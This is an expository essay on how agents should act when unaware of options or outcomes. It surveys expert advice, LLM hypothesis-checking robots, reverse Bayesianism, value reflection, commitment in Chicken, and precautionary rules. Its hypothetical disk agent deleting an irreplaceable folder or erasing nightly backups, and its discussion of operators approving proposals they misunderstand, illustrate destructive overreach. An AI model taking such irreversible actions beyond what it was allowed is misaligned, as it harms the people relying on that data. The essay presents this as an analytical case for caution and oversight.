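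This robot was unaware of its options in a fairly mild sense. Its designers could define every possible sequence in advance but did not know which ones were worth using. Random testing in a finite space keeps D constant, so the theorem guarantees eventual success. The disk agent is in a similar position if it can type any command, since the command that moves the folder to cheaper storage is one of a vast but definite set of strings. However, it can't recognise a good command the way the robot's sequences could be tested, by running one and seeing whether the robot fell over.

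### Learning of options from an expert

Some options cannot be found by any practical search. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a farmer whose barley comes out deformed. The farmer has never heard of the fungus that caused this, or of fungicide, and would be unlikely to discover either by planting more barley, but a neighbour can explain both in a minute.

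Their learning agent gets this kind of help from an expert. When the agent has been choosing badly, the expert names a better action, possibly one the agent has never heard of. The agent also asks questions when its experience doesn't make sense. Suppose two harvests have the same yield and protein content, the only things the agent believes it cares about, but one brings a lower reward. The agent infers that it cares about something else and asks what. The answer might be bad publicity. Or suppose the expert recommends one action over another, and later recommends the reverse in what looks to the agent like the same situation. The agent asks what was different, and may learn that temperature matters.

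The question about rewards lets the agent discover a missing objective, which a catch-all outcome cannot do. But the question works only if the agent's reward already reflects the publicity. Breaking the retention rule would not lower the disk agent's score, so that agent would have no reason to ask.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, of which seven were actions. The agent started out aware of one action and one outcome. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. After 3,000 steps, the researchers measured how far the agent's policy fell short of the best one. In the problem where the agent did best, its policy earned 0.34 less than the optimum on average, compared with 1.85 less for an agent that ignored signs that its model was incomplete. In the problem where it did worst, the shortfalls were 0.97 and 3.05. Agents that knew all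 the variables from the start had shortfalls below 0.1.

These gains came late, so in the first of those problems the agent earned less than 1% more total reward over the whole learning period than the agent that ignored the signs. A less tolerant expert sent up to 15 times as many messages, but each message used up a turn, and total reward fell by about 30%. The final policy was also slightly worse.

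Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, proved that such an expert keeps revealing new actions until the agent's expected loss is within the expert's tolerance. They extended the method to sequences of choices in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019). Both results assume an expert who knows the true problem and never makes a mistake. The expert doesn't list everything at the start because, they argue, people often can't state all they know about a task but can easily comment on a particular mistake. This seems right for farming and medicine, but the method helps less where nobody knows the good options yet.

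The advice also comes after the mistake. In the 2018 experiments, the expert normally stayed silent for 50 steps after each message, and then spoke only if more than 90% of the agent's choices in that time had been suboptimal. An agent that destroyed one irreplaceable folder and otherwise chose perfectly would have received no advice. The first of the 2019 papers uses the average size of the loss instead, so one very bad choice can prompt advice, but only after the folder is gone.

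### Guessing what is missing and checking

A language model can take over some of the expert's role by suggesting what might be missing. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that uses one this way. When asked to serve a heated chicken burger, the robot checks the request against its map of the home and finds no burger. A language model then proposes three kinds of hypotheses: that an object exists somewhere (there is a burger in the fridge), that it has some attribute (the burger is chicken), and that an action has some effect (pressing a certain button heats the food).

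Most hypotheses come with a condition that must hold before the robot can check them. For example, the robot must be holding a burger to check what kind it is. The planner treats each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, and penalizes an action ten times as heavily if it relies on an unknown one, so the robot tends to check first. If a check fails, the language model generates an alternative. In one task, the robot pressed a switch to turn off the living room light, saw that the light was still on, and tried the other switch. In another, it guessed that a microwave button added 10 seconds, saw that it added 5, and corrected its plan.

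Xiao and colleagues compared this method with planners that made no guesses and planners that treated their guesses as facts. They tried each approach with a conventional planning program and with a language model as the planner. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Setting | Planner | No guesses | Guesses treated as facts | Guesses checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and appliances | Conventional | 0% | 42% | 87% |
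| | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Simulated homes | Conventional | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Conventional | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

Without guesses, the conventional planner always failed, because it could not plan with a burger that was missing from its model. In the real home, all of the language model's improvement, and most of the conventional planner's, came from checking guesses. A planner that treated its guesses as facts might store the first remote control it found without checking that it had the red button the task specified. The models in the coin-fetching experiments also wrote likely connections into their plans as if they were certain. Each approach had only 15 runs in the real home. The experimenters retried failed basic skills until they worked, so the success rates measure planning, not the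 robot's reliability.

The method can look for something missing only if the request names it. The robot looks for a chicken burger because somebody asked for one, but it would not ask whether the guest has an allergy. It also assumes that the task is possible, and keeps guessing until it reaches a fixed limit. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can be too optimistic when risks matter, because it plans as if every check will succeed and has no degrees of confidence between true and false. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) also uses a language model to generate hypotheses about the state of a kitchen and what the person wants, but it assigns them probabilities and updates these by Bayes' rule.

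Checking a hypothesis can be risky. The robot finds out what a switch does by pressing it, which is harmless if the switch controls a living room light but not if it turns off a freezer.

### Whether searching for options makes an agent safer

An agent that suspects it has overlooked a good option has a reason to put off drastic action. Suppose the disk agent knows the folder might hold the only copy of something, so the best option it knows of is to compress the archive, worth 70. It thinks a search has a 20% chance of finding an option worth 98, and that searching would reduce the value of the outcome by 2. Searching first is worth 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 70 − 2 = 73.6, so the agent searches. If it has to free some space immediately, it can clear the cache, which does little harm, and use the time gained to look for something better.

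But this caution depends on the agent's other estimates. If the agent doesn't know about the danger to the only copy, it values deletion at 95. The same search is then worth 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 95 − 2 = 93.6, so it deletes the folder without searching. It still thinks it may be missing an option, but it expects little improvement over deletion. An agent that overrates a drastic action will undervalue the search for alternatives, so it needs to consider missing outcomes as well as missing options.

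A successful search can also do harm. An extra option never makes an agent worse off by its own estimates, because it can ignore the option, but the people it acts for may be worse off. Suppose the disk agent's designers remove deletion of the folder from its list and check that its utilities rank the remaining options sensibly. The agent then discovers that it can free 50 gigabytes in seconds by erasing the nightly backups. Since its utilities cover only gigabytes and hours, it rates this option at 100. The designers never checked whether their objective would handle that option, because they had not thought of it either. The robot that walked backwards also found a solution that nobody had in mind, though a harmless one.

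Testing new options is another source of danger. URMAX, the learning algorithm that Halpern and colleagues use to prove that near-optimal learning is possible, assumes that any action it has not yet tried often enough earns the highest possible reward, so it tries every action it discovers. Even in a toy problem with two states, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, its guarantee could need about 4 million trials of each action in each state. This method is unsuitable for learning about an action that destroys irreplaceable data, because a single trial would do the damage.

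The algorithm's measure of success does not reflect this problem, because it compares the agent's reward with the most that any policy can guarantee from every state. If some action leads to a state with no reward and no way out, that guarantee is zero, and an agent that has trapped itself there still counts as near-optimal. The result that the agent can learn to act near-optimally is therefore reassuring only where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

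By assumption, the explore action never changes the state, so it is harmless. This is realistic if exploring means thinking or running a simulation. The walking robot fell over thousands of times without damage because it was simulated. But the definition of a useful action covers only the robot's own safety. An action counts as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it out of control or changes nothing, so an action that knocks over a bystander could still count as useful.

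### Keeping to an approved list

An overseer can let an agent look for new options without letting it take them. Suppose two disk agents each run only the three commands their operator has approved. The first believes no other options exist, while the second knows there are others but won't use them without approval. They behave alike most of the time, but when all three commands look bad, the first agent picks the least bad one. The second can tell the operator that none of the three is good, suggest moving the folder to cheaper storage, and wait for an answer.

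For this to work, the list has to include stopping and asking. Otherwise the second agent has to choose a bad option even if it knows it should do something else, like a model taking a multiple-choice test with no "none of the above".

The household robot comes close to this arrangement. It has six basic skills: moving to a place, picking up, putting down, opening, closing and triggering a device. As it works, it adds to its model of the home, for example by learning what a switch does, but its list of skills stays the same. The barley agent, by contrast, can use an action as soon as it hears of it. It also acts at random in 30% of its trials in order to learn. If the expert recommends fungicide for one hot, damp season, the agent may then spray in a season when fungicide does no good.

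A list of approved actions can permit more than it seems to. "Trigger a device" covers a light switch, an oven and a fire alarm. A coding agent that may "submit a change" can do almost anything to the software. Every gait the walking robot discovered, and every fall, combined joint positions it could already reach. The shorter and more general the list, the less an overseer learns by reading it. For example, permission to delete files in a temporary folder rules out much more than a general permission to delete files.

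An agent with a narrower list can do less. Halpern and colleagues note that engineers can program a robot to walk on a level floor, but that programming it for situations such as walking over uneven rocks is practically impossible. They conclude that human engineers have to design the actions when discovering them would take too long. Approved lists therefore suit jobs that involve few kinds of situations or leave enough time to ask.

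Approval is also less useful when the approver doesn't fully understand the proposal. If the disk agent proposes to "remove redundant copies", an operator may agree without realising that these are the backups. The agent may not be hiding anything, since its model contains no reason why the backups would matter. An operator who asks which files the agent would delete, and whether anyone could restore them, is more likely to notice the problem than one who asks how much space the proposal would free.

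## Revising beliefs and commitments when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent that thinks of a new possibility has to fit it in with what it already believes. Suppose the disk agent wants to know why the server keeps filling up. It gives a probability of 0.6 to oversized log files and 0.4 to failed backups that leave fragments behind. Then it thinks of a third possible cause, an intruder storing files on the server. Its probabilities already add up to one, so it has to lower at least one of them to give the new explanation any probability.

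### Why Bayes' rule does not help

Under Bayes' rule, an agent that learns A changes its probability for B to P(A and B)/P(A). Steele and Stefánsson divide this into two steps: the agent becomes certain of A, and its beliefs conditional on A stay the same. Both steps require A to have had a probability beforehand, and the agent had assigned none to the intruder. The agent also hasn't observed anything or learned that there is an intruder, but has only thought of the possibility.

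Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish Bayesian learning, which shrinks the set of possible states, from discoveries, which can expand it. Some discoveries are of new consequences, as when Europeans learned after Columbus's voyages that sex could give them syphilis. Others are of new actions, such as starting a nuclear chain reaction.

In a third kind, people already know of an action and a consequence, and learn that the first can lead to the second, which they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not suspect that the bowls were spreading the fever. Bayes' rule fails here too, because it cannot raise a probability from zero.

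The agent also cannot decide in advance how it would respond to the thought of an intruder, because making that plan would require thinking of one.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø's answer is that the old probabilities should shrink in proportion. If A and B exclude each other and P+ stands for the agent's probabilities after the discovery, then

P+(A)/P+(B) = P(A)/P(B).

If the disk agent assigns the intruder a probability of 0.2, the other two causes share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2. Log files get 0.48 and failed backups get 0.32. If the agent later rules out the intruder, Bayes' rule reverses the change and restores the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

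Karni and Vierø derive the rule from a condition on choices. If two bets pay the same amount when the new possibility is true, the agent's preference between them should be the same as before it thought of that possibility. Suppose one bet pays $2 if log files are the cause and the other pays $3 if failed backups are. Before the agent thought of an intruder, each bet was worth $1.20, so it was indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything if there is an intruder, so the agent should still be indifferent, although each bet is now worth 96 cents. Log files must therefore still be one and a half times as likely as failed backups.

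The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's starting probabilities either. But an agent that thinks of a hypothesis late often already has evidence about it. The coin agent considered only a 0.4 and a 0.7 chance of heads, and then saw 50 heads and 50 tails. Suppose it now thinks of a fair coin, and judges that it should have given all three hypotheses one third at the start. If it redoes its calculation from there, the fair coin gets 88%, the 0.4 coin gets 11%, and the 0.7 coin gets almost nothing. The ratio between the two old hypotheses is still about 794 to 1, as the rule requires. But the agent learned much more by applying its old evidence to the new hypothesis than it would have by picking a probability for the fair coin and scaling down the other two.

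### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the old ratios sometimes ought to change. They quote the philosopher Anna Mahtani's example of a fair ten pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you realise some of these coins have Stonehenge on the back. The coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5, and any probability you give Stonehenge should come from the lion. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, the lion should drop to 0.4. Keeping heads and lion in their old ratio would put both at 0.45, and you would then believe that a fair coin lands heads less than half the time. Keeping all the old ratios would also require heads and tails to stay equal, and you can keep both ratios only by giving Stonehenge a probability of zero.

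The new possibility in that case is a special kind of tails, while in another of their examples it is a rival explanation. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that the two of them are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely compared with their being merely good friends, because what you saw is now weaker evidence of an affair.

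The same thing could happen to the disk agent. Suppose the files in the folder carry last night's date, so the agent thinks a colleague is probably still using them. If it then realises that the backup program may reset the dates, it should become more confident that the folder is abandoned.

A defender of fixed ratios could divide such cases into two steps. First the agent becomes aware of the surprise party, and the ratios stay fixed. Then it learns something about how good its evidence was, and they change. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, because nothing happens between the two steps that could count as learning. The defence also leaves the rule with little practical use, since the agent would still need to know how much the ratios should change in the second step.

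Steele and Stefánsson looked for a weaker general rule and did not find one. They considered a rule that keeps fixed only the probabilities conditional on the old possibilities, but the coin example is a counterexample to this rule too. Given that the result is either heads or a lion, the probability of a lion falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new possibility affects and those it does not.

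Steele and Stefánsson grant that the original rule may hold in the setting Karni and Vierø had in mind, where new states exclude all the old ones. It also holds whenever the new possibility favours neither of two old ones over the other. For example, someone who realises that her landlord might sell her flat has no reason to change her mind about whether the new neighbours will be noisy. They admit that the rule restricted to such cases is true by logic alone and gives no independent guidance. Still, the disk agent can use it to check its figures of 0.48 and 0.32, which are right if the thought of an intruder gives it no reason to favour log files over failed backups.

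### Awareness growth as a finer division

The arithmetic is different if the agent started with a catch-all. Suppose it had assigned a probability of 0.48 to log files, 0.32 to failed backups and 0.2 to "something else". When it thinks of the intruder, it can split the 0.2 into, say, 0.15 for the intruder and 0.05 for whatever remains. The other two probabilities need not change.

De Canson defends catch-alls against the objection that nobody could assign them a probability, and thinks all awareness growth works this way. The person with the wrapped book had thought only of novels, poems and "something else". Thinking of short stories divides "something else", just as realising that poems can be in prose or verse divides "poems". The space of possibilities stays the same size, but the agent can now distinguish more of its parts.

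Steele and Stefánsson use a catch-all only for agents that suspect they have missed something. For any other agent, the space of possibilities contains only what the agent is aware of, and it grows when the agent discovers something new. De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, objects that this has an absurd result. Suppose a filmgoer can name only two genres, thriller and comedy. If her space contains only these, the laws of probability require her to be certain that tonight's film is one or the other, and under standard decision theory she should then bet her life on it. But she need not believe that there are no other genres just because she can't name one. De Canson would exclude from the space only what the agent takes to be impossible.

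The two sides are partly answering different questions. De Canson asks how an agent should reason, while Steele and Stefánsson want to represent how the situation looks to the agent. A program whose table lists only two causes acts as if one of them must be true, and describing it as having a catch-all would hide that fault. But de Canson's objection gives the program's designer a good reason to include one.

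A catch-all doesn't make the rule of fixed ratios work in every case. It would help with the coin, because someone who had kept 0.1 for "tails, but no lion" could give it to Stonehenge without changing anything else. But someone who had kept 0.1 for "some other explanation" of the visit to the friend's house would still have to reconsider the probability of an affair after hearing of the party.

### Expecting one's awareness to grow

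An agent cannot predict which possibility it will think of next, but it may be able to predict how its present beliefs will change when it does. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called awareness reflection for this case. If an agent expects to become more aware and nothing else to happen to it, its present probability for any proposition should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely each is.

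In their example, you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You give 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather you have not thought of (it turns out to be mist). You expect that once you have thought of it, your probability for sun will be either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chances. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is your current probability for sun, so you satisfy awareness reflection. Now suppose cloud gets 0.2 when sun gets 0.6, and 0.6 when sun gets 0.2. Then you are certain that the ratio of sun to cloud will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3. Awareness reflection therefore permits a change in this ratio, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

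Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a betting argument. In a simple case, you give sun a probability of 0.4 now but are sure that you will give it 0.3 after thinking of mist. You would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is sunny, and later sell it back for 30 cents. You would lose 10 cents whatever the weather, and you could have predicted the loss when you bought the ticket.

For the disk agent, the principle works as a check on overconfidence. Suppose the agent knows from records of its past plans that its first estimate of the chance of some harmful side effect has averaged 2%, and its estimate after another hour's thought has averaged 6%. If it first estimates 2% for a similar new plan and expects to estimate 6% in an hour, it should estimate 6% now, even without knowing what it would think of in that hour.

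The principle does not apply if the agent expects its judgement to get worse, for example because somebody will tamper with it. Steele and Stefánsson mention mind-altering drugs, and experiences that change a person's outlook without improving it. The principle also applies only if the agent has some idea of what its later probabilities might be. It can show only that the agent's present and expected opinions agree, not that the average is right.

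A second principle is that an agent should not prefer deleting the folder to compressing the archive if it predicts that it would prefer compressing once it was more aware. Steele and Stefánsson point out that an agent that violated this principle would pay to stop itself from changing its mind. That can be sensible when someone understands more now than they will later. For example, a father of toddlers might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights. But an agent that violated the principle would be paying to act on less understanding.

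Further thought can still be useful under both principles. Suppose the disk agent values deletion at 95 and compression at 70. It thinks an hour's reflection has a 90% chance of raising its value for deletion to 100 and a 10% chance of lowering it to 50. The average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, so the agent expects no change in how much it values deletion. But if that value falls to 50, the agent will compress the archive instead and get 70. Thinking first therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, and the agent should do it if the hour's delay reduces the value of the outcome by less than 2.

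### Refining values

An agent can gain in the same way by working out what it cares about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. They see only two options, splitting it or fighting over it. When they think about why they want the orange, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind. "Split the orange" covers several actions, and one of them gives both men everything they wanted.

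In the formal model, an agent takes its best option, A, and divides it into two more specific versions. It does not yet know what values u₁ and u₂ it will give them, or the probability q that doing A would have meant doing the first version. But its present value for A has to equal the average it expects after reflection:

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

This is a reflection principle for values. London and Mohseni prove that if the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value, and reflection is free, it should expect to gain by reflecting. An agent that does A without reflecting gets a mixture of the two versions, but one that has told them apart can pick the better one. For example, if the agent is equally likely to compress the archive in a way worth 80 or a way worth 60, compressing it has an expected value of 70. Finding out which way is which raises that to 80.

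London and Mohseni summarise their advice as "refine, then maximize". If reflection uses resources, and the agent expects each round to yield less than the last, it should continue as long as the next round's expected gain exceeds the value of the resources used. For example, if the expected gains are 10, 4 and 1 and each round uses resources worth 3, the agent should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 8.

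Reflection can also help when an agent has two values and no way to trade one off against the other. For example, an agent might see only a choice between an honest answer that is unkind and a kind answer that is dishonest, but there may be a way of telling the truth that is better on both counts. As long as the agent cannot rule out finding such an answer, reflection has some chance of ending the dilemma.

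Reflection can also benefit both parties. In the bargaining model, each side gets half of everything before reflection. If reflection reveals that each wants only what the other does not, both payoffs double. Even where one player's gain seems to be the other's loss, one player's reflection raises the expected total payoff, at least if the players settle on the best equilibrium available. This result requires that the conflict might not be total, so it does not apply to chess or poker. The proof also assumes that what reflection adds to one player's payoff does not tend to come at the other's expense, a stronger condition than the theorem states.

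The gain for a single agent also assumes that the agent can choose between the versions it has distinguished. If the disk agent divides "delete the folder" into "delete junk" and "delete the only copy", it cannot choose between them, because it does not control what the folder contains. It gains from that distinction only if it can find out whether the folder holds junk or the only copy.

The theorem also measures the gain by the values the agent has after reflecting. Suppose both ways of compressing the archive are really worth 70, and reflection mistakenly raises the agent's value for one by 10 and lowers its value for the other by 10. The agent's average stays at 70, so it satisfies the principle, but it believes it has gained 10 when it has gained nothing, which is the optimizer's curse again. Reflection helps an agent whose values are better after reflecting than before, and the theorem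 cannot establish that they are. The disk agent could reflect for a long time without discovering the duty to keep experiment files.

### A commitment made too early

In every case so far, it has made sense for an agent to act on its fuller understanding. This is less obvious when the agent has made a commitment and other agents are responding to it.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that advanced AI systems could face similar pressure to commit before their rivals do. A system that commits early has had little time to think and may have missed something important, such as the other negotiator's unusual view of fairness.

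In their version of the game, the other driver moves first, but he can predict perfectly how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. If he knows she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares, and she gets −1. If he knows she would dare regardless, he swerves, and she gets 0. So Alice commits to daring no matter what he does.

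This commitment is hard to keep. If he did dare, swerving would give her −1 and daring −10, so an agent that decides afresh at each moment would swerve. He would predict that and dare. An updateless agent instead follows the plan that looked best at the start, even when later observations make another action look better. Alice is updateless, and she expects never to have to carry out the threat.

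But Alice has not conceived of a reckless driver, one who dares no matter what she plans. Suppose the other driver dares, which her model had ruled out, and the reckless type now occurs to her. Macé and colleagues compare two ways she could respond.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, had it thought of it. It then switches to the plan that would have been best given that probability, choosing only among plans that fit what it has already done. If p is the initial probability of a reckless driver, daring regardless is worth (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p to Alice. Swerving whenever he dares is worth −1, because both types of driver will then dare. Alice should therefore change her plan if p is above 1/10.

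| Initial probability of a reckless driver | Dare regardless | Swerve if he dares | What open-minded Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | dares |
| 20% | −2 | −1 | swerves |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | swerves |

Here, p is Alice's probability before she saw him dare. If p is 5%, open-minded Alice drives straight on and crashes, even though only a reckless driver would have dared against her plan. She accepts this because the same plan makes the other 95% of drivers swerve.

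The threshold depends on the payoffs. If Alice lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, she should abandon her plan for any p above 0.1%. The worse the outcome of carrying out a threat, the lower the probability at which a new possibility should change the plan.

### How an opponent can exploit an open mind

Suppose p is 20%. An ordinary driver who can predict Alice perfectly knows that if he dares, she will think of the reckless type, reconsider, and swerve in case he is one. So he dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got.

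Alice could avoid this by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, in which an agent reconsiders its plan unless doing so would let somebody exploit it. In this game, the compromise requires Alice to dare, just as she would if she were closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues reject both. By Alice's own revised estimate, daring regardless is worth −2 and swerving is worth −1. Open-mindedness makes her worse off by 1 against the 80% of drivers who exploit it and better off by 9 against the 20% who would have crashed into her, so she gains 1 on average (−0.8 + 1.8). An agent that never lets itself be exploited gives up this gain, and would have to drive into a reckless driver knowing its plan was bad. Macé and colleagues think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. They add that a closed-minded agent may have no plan to keep to, since a plan made before a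 possibility came to mind may not cover it.

The argument is convincing if Alice's revised probability is reasonable, but Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose it. If she gave every newly imagined type of driver the same probability as the type she already knew, she would give a reckless driver 50%. They call this unrealistic and suggest that she consider what kinds of processes produce the opponents she might meet. The choice matters because an agent that overestimates the probability of whatever has just occurred to it will give way to anybody who can suggest a frightening possibility. Using the initial probability gives it some protection, because the opponent's dare may bring the reckless type to mind but doesn't count as evidence for it.

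A catch-all would not have solved Alice's problem. If she had initially assigned 20% probability to "a driver who does not respond as I expect", and assumed such a driver would dare, she would have planned to swerve from the beginning. Ordinary drivers would then have dared, and she would again have got −1. She would, however, have avoided committing to a plan she later regretted.

Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons why an open-minded agent might sometimes want to stop considering new possibilities. Reconsidering takes computing effort, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, and other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict, which makes it a more effective threat. The last reason applies only when someone is predicting what the agent will do and adjusting to it. Suppose the disk agent has scheduled the folder for deletion at midnight, and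 at eleven it occurs to the agent that the folder may hold the only copy of the results. Nobody stands to gain from its hesitation, and it should cancel the deletion and check whether another copy exists.

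## Rules for caution when the model is known to be incomplete

The disk agent could cancel the midnight deletion because it thought of the danger at eleven, but often it will not think of the danger at all. It could still assign the unknown a probability and a utility, as Karni and Vierø propose, though it may have little basis for either number. Other researchers have looked for rules for how an agent can be careful when it suspects gaps in its model, even if it cannot estimate how likely or how bad an unlisted outcome would be.

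### Reasons to suspect a gap

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, argue that an agent can infer by induction that its list of options and outcomes is incomplete, which it cannot discover by studying the list. It remembers thinking of possibilities it had missed before, and it sees that other people overlook things it knows about, so it has no reason to consider itself an exception.

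Their companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), makes this precise. A claim has inductive support if it was true at some earlier time and, as far as the agent can now tell, was never false. The claim "there are possibilities I am unaware of" easily meets this definition. If the disk agent learned last month that deleting an open file frees no space, the claim was true the month before. The agent can never identify a time when the claim was false, because a month without surprises does not prove that the agent was aware of every possibility.

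A single surprise is therefore enough to show that an agent's model is incomplete, but judging which actions this affects is harder. Grant and Quiggin let an agent decide from experience that it understands some actions well enough to trust its model, while others could still surprise it. The agent can probably trust its model when clearing a cache for the thousandth time, but not when deleting an unfamiliar folder.

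Grant and Quiggin use inductive support to trigger rules that remove some plans from consideration. The agent then maximises expected utility over the remaining plans. Inductive support is not a probability, and Grant and Quiggin say that an agent cannot use it to calculate an expected payoff.

### Three rules for one decision

In their example, a decision-maker must approve a project or keep things as they are. She knows the project might do some environmental damage but has not thought of a much more serious hazard. She can pay for a study first, which would reveal the serious hazard if it exists.

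Grant and Quiggin use letters for the payoffs, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10, doing the study reduces the payoff by 2, and rejecting the project is worth 0. The project has a 20% chance of doing damage, which is worth −20 normally and −200 if the serious hazard is present. In the decision-maker's model, approval is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. If the serious hazard is present, approval is worth 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30.

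If she simply maximises expected value in her model, she approves the project without a study, because in that model the study only wastes 2.

Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the precautionary principle excludes any plan that is open to an unfavourable surprise, as long as she has a secure plan that no surprise can affect. Rejecting the project is secure, so she does that. She does not commission the study first, because it might reveal a hazard and leave her with no project after paying 2 for the study. Grant and Quiggin call this "somewhat perverse", since caution ought to favour finding out more.

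The modified form permits a plan that is open to surprise if she can add a fallback option, a later way out that limits the loss. She commissions the study and approves the project unless the study reveals the serious hazard. To count as a fallback, the way out has to satisfy

V − c_n > c_s,

where V is the plan's value in her own model, c_n is the cost of the precaution if there is no surprise, and c_s is the most she can lose if there is one. Here V is 6 and both costs are 2, so the condition holds.

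An observer who knew the chance of the serious hazard could work out what each rule is really worth.

| Chance of the serious hazard | Maximise in her own model | Strong precaution | Modified precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.2 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 30% | −4.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 80% | −22.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

In the example, maximising does best if the chance of an unfavourable surprise is below 1 in 15, modified precaution from there up to 2 in 3, and strong precaution above that. Grant and Quiggin prove more generally that strong precaution beats maximising exactly when maximising actually does worse than the secure plan. They also prove that if maximising does do worse and a fallback is available, modified precaution beats strong precaution whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not. This 50% threshold covers the least favourable fallback that meets the condition,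 which is why the example's threshold of 2 in 3 is higher.

The decision-maker does not know the chance of the hazard, but in this example she hardly needs to. Whatever the chance, modified precaution never does more than 2 worse than either of the other rules, because at worst it spends 2 on a study that turns out to be unneeded. Maximising can do 30 worse than strong precaution.

She can never justify any of this precaution from her own model, in which strong precaution loses 6 and modified precaution loses 2, with no benefit in return. Grant and Quiggin therefore judge a rule by whether it is "ecologically rational", meaning that it does better in the world as it is. She can sometimes judge this later, when she understands more, or infer it from how the rule has performed in similar decisions.

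Her plan depends on the fallback working. If the serious hazard had a 30% chance of being present and the study missed it half the time, the plan would be worth −2.3, and she would do better to reject the project outright. Such a study would not be a true fallback, because it would not limit the loss, but she might not know that.

The disk agent can use a backup as its fallback. Deleting with a backup is worth 90 in the agent's table, and a surprise would leave the agent only 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. Modified precaution therefore allows the deletion, as long as somebody would notice a problem in time.

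### Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle is best known from environmental policy. Participants at the 1998 Wingspread conference declared that people should take precautions against threats of harm even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2003 that no course of action is free of risk. A safety regulation, for example, uses money that could have reduced some other danger. He argued that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" because, strictly applied, it would rule out regulating, not regulating and anything in between.

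Strong precaution, as Grant and Quiggin define it, applies only when there is a secure plan, so it does not forbid everything. They concede that without a secure plan, there might be no decision that satisfies the principle. In *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, Grant and Quiggin (2014) add that the rule still allows a plan with a known chance of a known, limited loss, which the agent weighs in the usual way.

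But this defence works only if some plan is secure. In the example, rejecting the project is worth exactly 0 by assumption. The disk agent might think it safe to leave the disk alone, but a full disk could stop a database from recording orders. A doctor who withholds a new drug leaves the patient with the disease. If doing nothing is also open to bad surprises, neither form of precaution applies, and the agent returns to maximising in its own model. The modified rule therefore answers the objection that precaution forbids everything, but not the objection that it gives no direction when inaction is dangerous too.

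The 2014 paper offers a weaker rule that covers more of these cases. Under this rule, the agent chooses a plan whose result, even after a surprise, would be no worse than the worst outcome it has listed. The disk agent may not know everything that could happen if the disk fills up, but it may know that an operator is on duty and can free some space within ten minutes. In that case, leaving the disk alone could still have unexpected results, but probably not disastrous ones.

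The agent also has to know whether surprises in its field are usually bad. Grant and Quiggin intend their rules for "domains of unfavourable surprises", such as poorly understood risks to health or the environment. They give scientific research as the opposite case, because its purpose is to find what nobody expected. Strong precaution in research would stop an agent from running interesting experiments.

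### Making the proposer look

Grant and Quiggin think the principle makes most sense when one party proposes an action and another approves it. Suppose a company proposes a project to a regulator. The company would receive the whole benefit and pay for any study, while the public would suffer any damage. If the regulator approves whatever looks good in her own model, the company has no reason to commission a study. If it suspects a hidden hazard, it has a reason to avoid one, because a study could change the decision only by getting the project rejected.

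The company's incentives change if the regulator rejects any project that nobody has studied. With the numbers above, the company expects to gain from a study if the chance of the serious hazard is below 80%. A study is in the public interest only up to 67%, so the company might commission a few that are not worth their cost, but this is a much smaller problem than having no studies at all.

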